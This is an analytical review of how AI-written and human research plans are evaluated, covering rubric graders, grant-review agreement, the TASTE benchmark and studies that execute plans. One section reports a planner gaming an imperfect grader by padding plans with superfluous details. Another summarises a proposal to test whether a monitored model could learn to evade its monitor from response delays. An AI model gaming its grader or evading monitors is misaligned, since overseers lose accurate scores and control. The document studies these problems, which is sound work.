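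Criteria seem to be less reliable the more judgement a "yes" requires. When Goel and colleagues compared the models' judgements, pairs of models reached a kappa between 0.57 and 0.63 on whether a plan covered everything in a criterion, but only between about 0.20 and 0.35 on whether it had overlooked flaws or gave good reasons. Most of Huang and colleagues' questions are about whether the plan includes something, which is the more reliable kind. But a plan can include a badly designed control experiment, so the marks on which judges agree most may reveal less about how good the plan is.

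Strict marking can still allow a fair comparison, since it can lower all plans' scores by a similar amount. The experts judged that the original model satisfied 73.8% of criteria and the trained one 79.8%. On the full test set, the three models' averages were much lower, at about 26% and 31%, but the difference between the planners was about 6 points in both cases. Averaging over many goals also reduces the effect of random errors. Rubric scores may therefore be good enough to show that one planner is better than another while still being unreliable for choosing between two plans for the same study.

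Even average scores can mislead if the rubric omits something that affects the judge's overall preference. Claude Sonnet 4 gave plans for medical goals an average rubric score of 38.8% when the original model wrote them and 43.5% when a version trained on medical papers did. But when Claude compared whole plans, it preferred the trained version's in only 28.5% of cases, while GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred them in 60.7% and 69.1%. Goel and colleagues report relative improvements of 12–22% across fields, but they had human comparisons only for machine learning. In other fields the evidence comes only from model judges, so it is hard to know whether Claude was right about the medical plans.

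### When the planner learns to please the grader

The Qwen grader's scores for the planner kept rising throughout training. Goel and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4, which they considered a stronger grader, score plans from different stages of training. Claude's scores did not count towards the reward. The two graders' scores rose together at first, but Claude's began to diverge from Qwen's after about step 120.

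This is called over-optimisation. At first, the easiest way for a planner to raise its score from an imperfect grader may be to write better plans. Later, it can gain more from features that the grader rewards by mistake. For example, the later plans contained more superfluous details, which Goel and colleagues think may have led the Qwen grader to rate them as more specific. Specificity as graded by Claude stopped improving after about step 140.

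Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100 for their main results, which avoided the worst of the problem but not all. The Qwen grader's marks for cost and effort rose during training while Claude's fell, and the experts had a low opinion of the feasibility of the step-100 version's plans. Stopping early helps with errors that appear late in training, but the grader's poor judgement of cost seems to have had an effect by step 100.

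This remedy also requires a better grader than the one used in training. A company training the most capable model available has no stronger model to use, so human experts would have to do the checking, as Goel and colleagues point out. Benchmarks face a similar risk. If developers tune their agents to score well on a public plan metric, higher scores may no longer mean better plans, even if the metric worked well on earlier agents.

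### Criteria that repeat the question

In *PaperGym*, a framework for the same kind of training, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that between 11.9% and 34.1% of the criteria in the existing datasets they examined could be inferred from the question alone. A planner can satisfy some of these by paraphrasing the question, which is a simpler way to earn undeserved marks. In the tool-documentation example, about half of the criteria test requirements that the goal already states.

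To prevent this, Wang and colleagues take the question and the criteria from different parts of the paper. They first summarize each paper's goal, background, method and experimental design, leaving out numerical results. The question comes only from the goal and background, and the reference answer only from the method and experimental design. A model then proposes some criteria from the question alone and others from the question and answer together. After removing duplicates, it ranks the criteria by importance and keeps ten. With this method, only 3.7% of the criteria could be inferred from the question.

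They also found that the study-specific criteria in earlier datasets were almost entirely about the method, while general guidelines covered the experiments. In their own dataset of 20,000 papers from computer science, physics and economics, 36.2% of the criteria are about experiments. They made two tests from newer papers. The first gives the planner the goal and background and asks for a method. The second also supplies the paper's method and asks for experiments to test it, so a planner that proposed a weak method can still show that it can design experiments.

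Models score much lower on the new tests of methods and experiments than on the machine-learning part of ResearchPlanGen. GPT-5.1 satisfied 61.7% of the criteria on ResearchPlanGen, 36.6% on the methods test and 34.1% on the experiments test. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 60.0%, 36.2% and 39.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded all three tests, so the choice of judge does not explain the gap.

Wang and colleagues attribute high marks on older datasets to planners being able to get them too easily, which would fit these results. But the scores would also fall if the new criteria depended more on choices the original researchers happened to make. A criterion that follows from the question is often one that every sound plan must meet. One that doesn't may test an expert's background knowledge, or whether the planner guessed what one team did. The ranking step makes the second possibility more likely, because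 it favours criteria that match the main decisions in the paper's own answer. Removing criteria that repeat the question could therefore make the rubric depend more on one team's decisions.

The training results are encouraging but do not settle this. Wang and colleagues showed the criteria to a copy of the planner, trained the planner to imitate that copy, and then used the criteria as a reward. This raised three small models' average scores across five benchmarks by 4.8 to 5.6 points. Under the same training method, a model trained on their data won 58.1% of three-way comparisons, while the same model trained on RubricHub Science, another rubric dataset, won 28.2%. The data seem to teach something useful, but two of the five benchmarks use the team's own rubrics and three use other groups' rubrics, so a weakness shared by extracted rubrics might not show up.

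### Hindsight and one team's choices

Papers usually leave out abandoned attempts, so a rubric extracted from one may penalize a planner for failing to anticipate a discovery that nobody had made yet, or for choosing a different but equally good method.

The jailbreak rubric has clear examples of the second problem. The research idea calls for "representative jailbreak strategies", but the methods section of the rubric has a separate question for each of seven types of attack, including genetic algorithms and translation into other languages. A plan that chose three of these types and explained why they were representative would fail four of the seven questions. Such questions evidently remained even though Huang and colleagues had told the model not to ask about anything unique to the paper's plan and had shown it several overly specific questions with corrections.

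Some evidence suggests that the problem is limited. Experts in Goel and colleagues' study rated each criterion from 1 to 5, where 3 meant a design choice that a good plan might make differently and 4 meant a feature that was probably necessary. They gave 84% of the criteria a 4 or 5. A sound but unusual plan might therefore fail an average of 1.6 criteria out of 10 and lose about 16 points. This error is tolerable for identifying very bad plans, but it is larger than the 6-point difference between the trained planner and the original.

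The 84% may also be too high because the experts saw the criteria before deciding which were necessary. A requirement can seem obvious to someone who has just read it, even if they might not have thought of it independently. The eight experts who reviewed Huang and colleagues' rubrics gave the different parts average ratings between 4.0 and 4.75 out of 5, but they were asked whether the questions covered the essentials, which is a better way to find missing questions than excessive ones.

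The reference solutions in ResearchPlanGen, which describe the source papers' own approaches, satisfied only 24.1% of the rubric criteria when graded by Claude Sonnet 4, less than the small planner after training (29.7%). If the rubrics did little more than describe the papers, these solutions should have scored close to 100%. Goel and colleagues attribute the low score to important details that Llama 4 Maverick left out when it summarized the papers. The result shows that matching the original team's choices is not enough to score well under Goel and colleagues' guidelines, and that the plan behind a successful study can score poorly because of how it was written up.

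The trained planners also seem to have learned more than the habits of particular teams. The version that Goel and colleagues trained only on medical papers showed relative improvements of 15% on machine-learning goals and 17.5% on the preprints. Choices specific to a medical study would help little there, so the planner probably learned general habits, such as giving details and including controls. Those habits are useful, but the test can't show whether the rubrics also penalize good alternatives.

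The planner can also benefit from hindsight. The tool-documentation goal, for example, already includes the idea of revising the documentation according to how models use the tools, which may have been the hardest part for the original researchers to think of. A high score therefore shows that a planner can develop an idea into a study, but not that it would have had the idea. The rubrics also contain little information about failed projects, because they come from papers about completed studies. If failed projects met the same criterion, it could be necessary for a good plan without helping to predict which plans will succeed.

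A more direct test would use research questions that two teams tackled independently. An evaluator could extract a rubric from each paper, write up both teams' plans in the same detail, and score each plan against both rubrics. If experts considered both plans sound but each plan scored much lower on the other team's rubric than on its own, the difference would be an estimate of how many marks depend on one team's choices.

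## How far experts agree about research plans

That test would need experts to say whether both plans were sound, and experts often disagree about research plans. Most of the evidence comes from funding agencies, which have for decades asked experts to judge plans. Almost all of those plans were written by people rather than agents.

### Agreement between grant reviewers

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. They studied the scores and written comments that 43 reviewers gave to 25 applications. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, put Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, at 0.084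 for the individual scores, which is barely above chance.

The reviewers also met in panels, as they would at the NIH. After discussion, agreement (alpha) was 0.665 among members of the same panel but −0.052 between panels. Members of the same panel agreed more than before, but different panels were no more likely to reach the same verdict.

The applications in this experiment varied little in quality. The NIH had funded all of them, some immediately and others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. Reviewers might agree more about a set that included weak applications.

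Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, did not limit themselves to successful applications. They analysed about 89,000 reviews of 24,690 applications to four Norwegian funders. Their main measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications, rather than from differences between reviewers or from chance. For a single review, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging several reviews raises the reliability:

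reliability of k reviews = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

At the Norwegian Research Council, the intraclass correlation for one review is 0.23, so the average of three reviews has a reliability of 0.47. The council would need 11 reviews of each application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. The other funders would need 8 to 14.

Choosing better reviewers may not increase agreement much. Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists in an application's field to agree more than general panel members, but specialists disagreed roughly 15% more. They may have received harder applications or noticed more points open to dispute. Reviewers responsible for an in-depth review disagreed roughly 6% less than ordinary panel members.

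Some reviewers are also harsher than others. One of the NIH researchers, quoted in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), said that reviewers were consistent in their own scoring but differed in the score they gave for the same number of weaknesses. In the Norwegian data, however, correcting for each reviewer's general harshness or leniency would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications.

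There is some evidence of higher agreement. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme for Research*, found that reviewers of applications to a European research programme generally gave similar scores. They suggest that the applications' high quality may partly explain this. Reviewers who give almost every application a high mark will have similar scores even if they disagree about which applications are best. The Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, had both the smallest differences between reviewers' scores and the lowest intraclass correlation.

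Reviewers may also agree more about weak applications than about strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) measured how often pairs of reviewers put an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding threshold. The pairs agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones. Part of the gap arises because most of the scale is on the rejection side of the threshold. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5, with a threshold of 2, reviewers who score an application 2.5 and 4.5 both reject it despite being two points apart. Still, for a yes-or-no funding decision, reviewers were more dependable at rejecting poor applications than at identifying the best.

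### Grant scores and later output

Low agreement would matter less if the panels' final scores still predicted which projects did well. Li and Agha (2015) analyzed more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that those with better scores tended to have more publications and citations. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) repeated the analysis for the 102,740 grants that scored in the best 20% and found that scores predicted productivity poorly within this group. They chose this range because the NIH now seldom funds applications that score below it.

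Within this group, scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in citations. A grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

All these projects were funded, and funders seldom learn how rejected ones would have turned out. For example, *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* covers only the 227 funded applications out of 2,063. Leaving out low-scoring applications weakens the correlation between scores and output, even when reviewers are good judges. A rough calculation assuming bell-shaped distributions and a linear relation suggests that a correlation of 0.5 among all applications would shrink to about 0.26 among the top-scoring fifth.

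Fang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.09 among the top fifth of applications. The same calculation, run in reverse, gives a correlation of about 0.19 among all applications. The lack of data on unfunded projects therefore explains some of the weak correlation, but the scores would probably still be poor predictors if the NIH had funded everyone.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of success. A project that sensibly stopped after a negative pilot, as most runs of Plan A would, might receive none. Budget cuts can also make scores look more predictive than they are. When the NIH funded an application despite a relatively poor score, it often cut the budget, which could have reduced the project's output. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers should identify only the best 20% of applications, and that the NIH could choose among those by lottery.

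### Registered reports

A registered report goes through peer review twice. At stage one, the researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they have any results. The reviewers consider whether the question is worth asking and whether the methods could answer it, and they can ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it agrees in principle to publish the study whatever the results. At stage two, the reviewers check whether the researchers followed the plan and whether the data support their conclusions.

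The Norwegian study of grant reviewers is itself a registered report. Hesselberg and colleagues published the plan as *Registered report protocol* in 2025, before they ran any statistical analysis. Four of their 15 predictions were right, and for another four the effect was significant in the opposite direction. In an ordinary paper, they could have left out the failed predictions or rewritten them to fit the results.

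The example also shows that reviewers can approve a plan with serious flaws. Six of the predictions compared one research field with another, such as the humanities with technology, but the planned analysis compared each field only with a category called "Other", so it could not test these predictions directly. The planned code also reversed the relationship between applications, programmes and funders. Hesselberg and colleagues corrected and disclosed both mistakes. Both were in the original plan, so a reviewer could in principle have caught them at stage one.

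Comparisons between registered reports and ordinary papers can't easily show how much stage-one review improves research, because researchers choose which route to take. More careful researchers may prefer registered reports, and their papers might have been better even without the review. A journal's decision to accept a plan also doesn't show how good the plan is compared with other accepted plans.

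### Experts' judgements of AI safety proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built the *TASTE* benchmark as part of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. It tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The team asked researchers to judge proposals written by a language model.

They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the programme, and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have motivated each one. After discarding poor questions and adding some of their own, they had 45 questions. The model wrote 80 short proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering reduced these to three.

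One proposal concerns a model that is monitored because it might try to cause harm. The study would test whether the model could learn to evade the monitor from clues such as delays in the responses. It would compare attackers that know only the monitoring system's rules, attackers that have also seen records of earlier sessions, and attackers that know the system's exact settings. If even knowing the exact settings doesn't help, the clues probably don't matter in this case, so a negative result would also be informative.

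Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, four assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher), and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then met in pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. This avoids the problem with measuring agreement within NIH panels, because the researchers being compared had not discussed the proposals with each other. The table shows how often they preferred the same proposal when both answered the same question.

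| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Agreement by chance would be 50%. Discussion did not improve agreement overall, and afterwards only the strongly confident judgements were clearly better than chance. The 68% is based on about 60 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points, and the rise from 59% could be luck. Some evidence suggests that discussion did more than average out the partners' errors, because averaging their original scores gave only 57% agreement.

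Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and used a model, Claude Fable 5, to classify the causes of 129 disagreements. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and ease of completion differently. The first kind is roughly a disagreement about the probabilities in a plan's ex ante value, and the second about the utilities. Another 32% came from misreading a proposal, not knowing about earlier work, or confusing text. More careful preparation could remove many of these, but it would not settle what the researchers should expect or value.

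### What filtering for agreement gains and removes

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if a researcher scored the two at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both judgements after discussion. The proposals in a pair could answer different questions. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances. The final benchmark has 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

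Scores from researchers in other discussion pairs agreed with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. In many cases, none of these researchers had scored both proposals, so the estimate compares one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's score for the second. Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs of proposals for which a single outside researcher had scored both.

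Filtering makes the answer key more meaningful. If the answers matched other experts' preferences only 53% of the time, a model's low score would be weak evidence of poor judgement. The filter uses one researcher's confidence and scores without checking whether the others agreed, so it doesn't guarantee the 77% agreement.

The agreement rate may still be too high, because the team chose the filters partly by checking which ones raised agreement in the same data. The team also collected judgements on 24 more questions from only four of the researchers, using a slightly different process. Agreement on these questions was much lower, and the team left them out of the benchmark. One researcher supplied about 40% of the benchmark's answers. Agreement falls to about 70% without the four most frequent proposals.

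The filter also removes most of the choices that a laboratory would find difficult. After discussion, the researchers expressed 353 preferences between proposals for the same question. They were strongly confident in only 65 of these, and only 19 of the 65 had a gap of at least two points. A laboratory choosing among three reasonable plans for one problem will usually face a choice more like the other 334, so a model could do well on TASTE and still be little help with close decisions.

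### How models did, and whether anyone had enough time

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released up to July 2026. Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. The confidence intervals extend about ten points either way, so the ranking is mostly noise and even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance.

The models did especially badly on pairs that answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 31% of these when it could see the question, compared with 69% of the pairs that answered different questions. The models tended to choose the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were told to judge the research itself. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 same-question pairs.

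Some of the models' errors may also come from having different priorities than the researchers, rather than from failing to notice what the researchers noticed. Baig and colleagues had five models rate which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models rated as more novel, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51. The models' own preferences had little relation to their novelty ratings but closely matched their importance ratings.

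A reasonable objection is that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. Most models wrote no more than a few thousand tokens (words or parts of words) for each comparison and had no partner to point out a misreading.

The team varied how much reasoning each model did before answering. Fable 5 improved from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, but it was the only model that improved both at comparing two proposals and at scoring them one at a time. More reasoning doesn't seem to be enough for most models, although discussion between models might help more.

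The objection applies more strongly to people, and Baig and colleagues partly accept it. In a separate exercise without discussion or confidence ratings, researchers compared model-written proposals with paraphrased human ones. They preferred each kind about half the time, but they also agreed with one another only about half the time. The team concluded that the exercise would have needed more time and a discussion stage.

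In December 2025, the team also entered two model-written proposals in a real selection meeting without telling the selectors. One ranked last and the other 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that a model had written them, which the team attributes partly to quick reviewing and partly to the quality of the proposals.

### Predicting where an idea was published

Journals' past decisions could provide an answer key, so evaluators wouldn't have to ask several experts about every plan. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tested this idea most thoroughly in management research. They used 120 articles published after June 2025, 30 from each of four journal tiers. They reduced each article to a pitch containing its research question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results or names. Judges had to say which tier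 of journal had published it.

The experts were 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who each rated eight pitches. Another 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers also took part. The study tested 11 leading models, then fine-tuned (further trained) four others on 4,479 pitches, each labelled with the tier of the journal that had published the article.

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
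| Random guess | 25% |
| 11 leading models, average | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| Experts, individually | 36.2% |
| Best of the 11 models (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Experts, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Fine-tuned models | 55.0–59.2% |

The majority votes leave out pitches that ended in a tie. The experts' agreement on the exact tier was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.047. When Gong and colleagues counted disagreements between closer tiers as smaller, alpha was 0.307. The experts seem to have had a rough shared sense of which pitches were better, but to have put the boundaries between tiers in different places.

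The same may be true of the models. Six of the 11 never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. But when Gong and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two pitches, where chance is 50%, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.3%. GPT-4.1 improved from 76.0% to 84.3% after fine-tuning. The models therefore distinguished better-placed pitches from worse-placed ones much more often than the four-tier test suggests. Much of the improvement from fine-tuning on that test may have come from learning where the boundaries between tiers lie.

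A journal's tier is a doubtful measure of a plan's quality. Editors decide after seeing the finished article, so a modest idea with excellent data may appear in a better journal than a good idea whose study went badly. Gong and colleagues call the tiers a proxy for how a field evaluates work, and warn that the models may inherit the field's preference for incremental research over novel research. Every article in the test was also good enough to be published somewhere. The pitches leave out the methods, so the test covers only part of what makes a research plan good.

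The pitches may contain hindsight too, because they come from finished articles whose theoretical framing may have improved during peer review at a leading journal. When Gong and colleagues shortened the pitches and removed much of the framing, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but a smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. At least some of the models relied heavily on how the idea was presented.

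Gong and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned models can't just be picking up superficial cues, because they performed near chance before the training. This argument is weak, since the models could have learned from the training which phrases or topics go with which tier. Fine-tuned models may be useful for predicting what editors will accept, but a laboratory that used one to choose plans would favour those that resemble published work, whether or not they were the best.

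### What expert agreement can establish

Low agreement limits how useful one expert's score is. In standard measurement theory, a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A single review at the Norwegian Research Council has a reliability of 0.23, so its correlation with the true quality of an application is at most about 0.48. The average of 11 reviews could reach about 0.88. Developers who test a model judge against one expert per plan may reject a good judge because the expert's scores are noisy.

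Experts, like model judges, can agree closely and still be wrong. Panels that never met could make the same mistake if, for example, everyone in the field underrated unfamiliar methods. Independent agreement is better evidence than agreement reached after discussion, but it can't show that highly rated plans lead to better research.

The rubric studies described earlier suggest that experts are more dependable when they check a plan for a particular item, or when researchers average their verdicts over many plans, than when they choose between two plans for the same study.

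When experts disagree about a plan, their reasons may be more useful than the average of their scores. Suppose one expert gives a plan a 2 because she expects its main technique to fail, and another gives it a 4 because he expects it to work. A small pilot study could show who is right. If they gave the same scores because one of them thinks the question is unimportant, a pilot won't help, and the laboratory will have to decide whose priorities to follow. The average is 3 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

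## Whether plans that score better turn out better

A pilot study may settle a disagreement about one plan. To find out whether plan scores predict results in general, researchers have to score many plans, carry them all out, and compare the scores with the results. This is expensive, and few people have done it.

### Research ideas before and after execution

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to each carry out one research idea. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Each idea proposed a new way of prompting language models, for purposes such as reducing bias or solving maths problems, and experiments to test it. In an earlier study, experts had scored the same ideas without seeing any results.

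The participants named their preferred topics, and each received a random idea from those topics without learning who had written it. They had three months to carry out the idea, spent an average of 103 hours, and each wrote a short paper on the work. They could adjust experimental details but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

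The table gives the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | After | Change | Model ideas, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

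Before execution, the model's ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. After execution, their scores fell significantly more on all four, and they finished below the human ideas. The overall score of the human ideas also fell, so reviewers may be stricter about finished work than about proposals. But that would affect both groups, and the model's ideas fell by 1.35 points more.

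The evidence that the model's ideas ended up worse than the human ideas is weaker than the evidence that their scores fell. If every review counts as a separate observation, the human ideas score significantly higher after execution on everything except novelty. But the four or five reviews of one project all reflect how that project went, so they are not independent. When the reviews are averaged into one score per idea, none of the differences after execution is significant, and Si and colleagues say they could not confirm the hypothesis they had registered in advance. The fall is easier to detect because comparing each idea's scores before and after execution removes much of the variation between ideas.

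Neither group did very well. The effectiveness score was a prediction before execution and a description of the results afterwards. After execution, the average project in each group scored between 3 (the new method was mostly on a par with existing ones) and 5 (mixed results).

### Why the model's ideas lost more

The study provides some evidence that poor execution doesn't explain the result. Reviewers judged that participants had followed both kinds of idea about equally faithfully (6.48 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.42 for the model's), and gave the code for both the same average mark. The people who carried out the model's ideas spent less time on them (94 hours against 113) but were slightly more familiar with their topics. Another 23 people signed up but didn't finish. Si and colleagues attribute 22 of these cases to personal reasons and the other to an idea that was too vague to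 carry out.

The participants made about as many changes to the model's ideas as to the human ones, averaging 3.1 and 2.9. In six of the model's ideas, the participant replaced a proposed evaluation by people with an automatic one to save time and money. One of the replaced evaluations would have had native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers. An early reviewer thought this could be a major contribution, and a later one complained that it was missing. Leaving out all six ideas did not change the conclusions.

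The best explanation is that the two sets of reviewers considered different things. Those who saw only the idea often assumed the method would work and said little about the design of the experiments. Those who saw the finished project nearly always discussed the results, and many also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs or unsuitable measures.

Reviewers could have spotted some of these weaknesses in advance. They could have questioned the cost of the panel of native speakers, and they could have looked up the datasets and found that one of the model's ideas relied on data that did not exist. A rubric covering costs, datasets and comparisons might therefore have narrowed the gap, although reviewers could not have used it to determine whether the method would work.

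The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because the methods did not change. The later reviewers may have known of more recent papers, but that should have lowered the human ideas' scores too. Outcome bias may have contributed, since these reviewers had read the often disappointing results before rating the ideas.

### Whether the scores ranked the ideas correctly

On average, experts overrated the model's ideas. The scores could still have been useful if the higher-rated ideas within each group had done better. Here are the correlations between the scores before and after execution.

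| Measure | Human ideas | Model ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 0.16 | −0.09 |

Most of these correlations are close to zero, but the groups were small. With 24 ideas, a correlation of −0.32 is compatible with a true value from about −0.64 to 0.10, and a correlation of 0.17 with one from about −0.25 to 0.54. The study is therefore too small to show whether the scores are useless or moderately useful.

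The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also dates from 2024 and is several generations behind current models, whose ideas may hold up better. Every idea was about prompting, which Si and colleagues chose because it takes unusually few resources to test. They warn that the results may not apply to research that involves large-scale training or data collection.

Researchers still often evaluate idea generators on the text of the ideas. In *Tree-of-Ideas* (2026), for example, three model judges and five researchers score "expected effectiveness", the kind of prediction that proved 1.88 points too high for Claude's ideas. Better writing can raise such scores considerably. In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, Zhang (2026) had a small model expand rough ideas into proposals with datasets, baselines and measures. The same model then scored them, and the average rose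 from about 3.9 to 6.4, where 6 counts as high. The expanded proposals may well be better, but nobody has carried them out, and Zhang says the scores are no substitute for doing so.

A plan that scores higher may not turn out better. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) paired 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites of the same ideas. A judge that read only the text rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and letting it look up related work did not prevent this. Some of those ten rewrites may be better. But researchers often change an idea because an experiment has shown a problem with it, and a judge that sees only the final text can't tell which features an experiment has already justified.

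### Plans by agents on shorter tasks

Software agents can carry out hundreds of plans in the time that a researcher needs for one. Oota and colleagues had three models plan and carry out tasks from four benchmarks, using four modes of planning:

- **Predefined:** the agent writes a complete plan and never changes it.
- **Sequential:** the agent carries out one step at a time and revises the rest of the plan when necessary.
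- **Hierarchical:** the agent divides the task into subgoals, divides those into smaller steps, and hands the steps to separate workers.
- **Search:** the agent writes up to four rival plans and tries each from a fresh start, and a model judge picks the best run.

Each mode had its own executor, which enforced the plan's structure. For comparison, the researchers gave plans to a general-purpose agent that chose one action at a time and could ignore them. The table shows the percentage of runs in which this agent followed its plan.

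| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena (websites) | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma-4's 12.1% on software bugs. These figures come from a program that looks for every step of the plan in the declared order. The agent may take extra actions in between, but if it misses a single step, it counts as not having kept to the plan.

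Longer plans are bound to do worse on such a test, because the agent has more steps to carry out. On household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 36.7% of its plans with four or five steps, as expected if it had an 80% chance of carrying out each step. At that rate it would keep to about 23% of plans with six or seven steps, close to the actual 21.4%. Gemma-4 fell from 49.6% to 4.8%, far below the 36% that the same calculation gives, so longer plans seem to have caused it additional trouble.

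Oota and colleagues had a model judge score the initial plans for the household tasks on Agent GPA's scale from 0 to 3. The judge did not see the execution. The table compares the average scores with the agent's success rate.

| Mode | DeepSeek-V4, plan score | Success | Qwen3.6, plan score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose agent with a plan | 2.84 | 48% | 2.76 | 54% |
| Predefined | 2.75 | 55% | 2.44 | 56% |
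| Sequential | 2.84 | 64% | 2.66 | 68% |
| Hierarchical | 2.72 | 85% | 2.82 | 74% |
| Search | 2.53 | 91% | 1.94 | 79% |

For both models, the search mode had the lowest plan scores and the highest success rate. A developer who chose the mode with the highest plan scores would have picked a less successful one.

Within a mode, the scores were little better at predicting which tasks an agent would complete. Oota and colleagues report 20 correlations between plan quality and success, two for each combination of model and mode. They range from −0.061 to 0.181, with an average of 0.03, and 11 of them are negative. Each is based on 134 tasks and has a margin of error of about 0.17. Chance alone would put about one of the 20 outside that margin, so even the 0.181 is weak evidence of a link.

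### What the weak correlation means

A correlation this low could mean that plan quality hardly affects the outcome, that the judge can't recognize a good plan, or that problems with the measurements hide the link. The measurements are suspect for several reasons.

The judge gave almost every plan a high score. When scores hardly vary, correlations weaken, as they did for the top-scoring NIH grants. This effect is called range restriction. DeepSeek-V4's sequential plans averaged 2.84, and the judge could give only whole numbers up to 3, so at least 84% of them scored a 3. Any correlation for these 134 plans therefore depends on the few that scored lower, which number at most about 21.

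About 48 of those 134 tasks failed. Even if all 21 lower-rated plans had belonged to failed tasks, 27 failures would still have had top-rated plans, and the correlation would have been only about 0.58. The two highest correlations in the study, 0.158 and 0.181, come from Qwen3.6's search plans, the only combination with an average score below 2. Those scores had more room to vary, which fits the explanation, although both correlations are still small.

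Noise in the measurements also lowers a correlation, an effect called attenuation. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the outcomes)

The true correlation is the one researchers would find if both reliabilities were 1, meaning no random error. Jia and colleagues' similar judge had an alpha of 0.63, which is a rough guide to the reliability of the plan scores.

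Repeated runs can show how reliable the outcomes are. In search mode, DeepSeek-V4 failed 8.2% of household tasks in a single run. It failed the same task twice 3.7% of the time, compared with the 0.7% expected if every task had been equally hard. The rate was higher because some tasks were harder than others, which implies a reliability of about 0.4.

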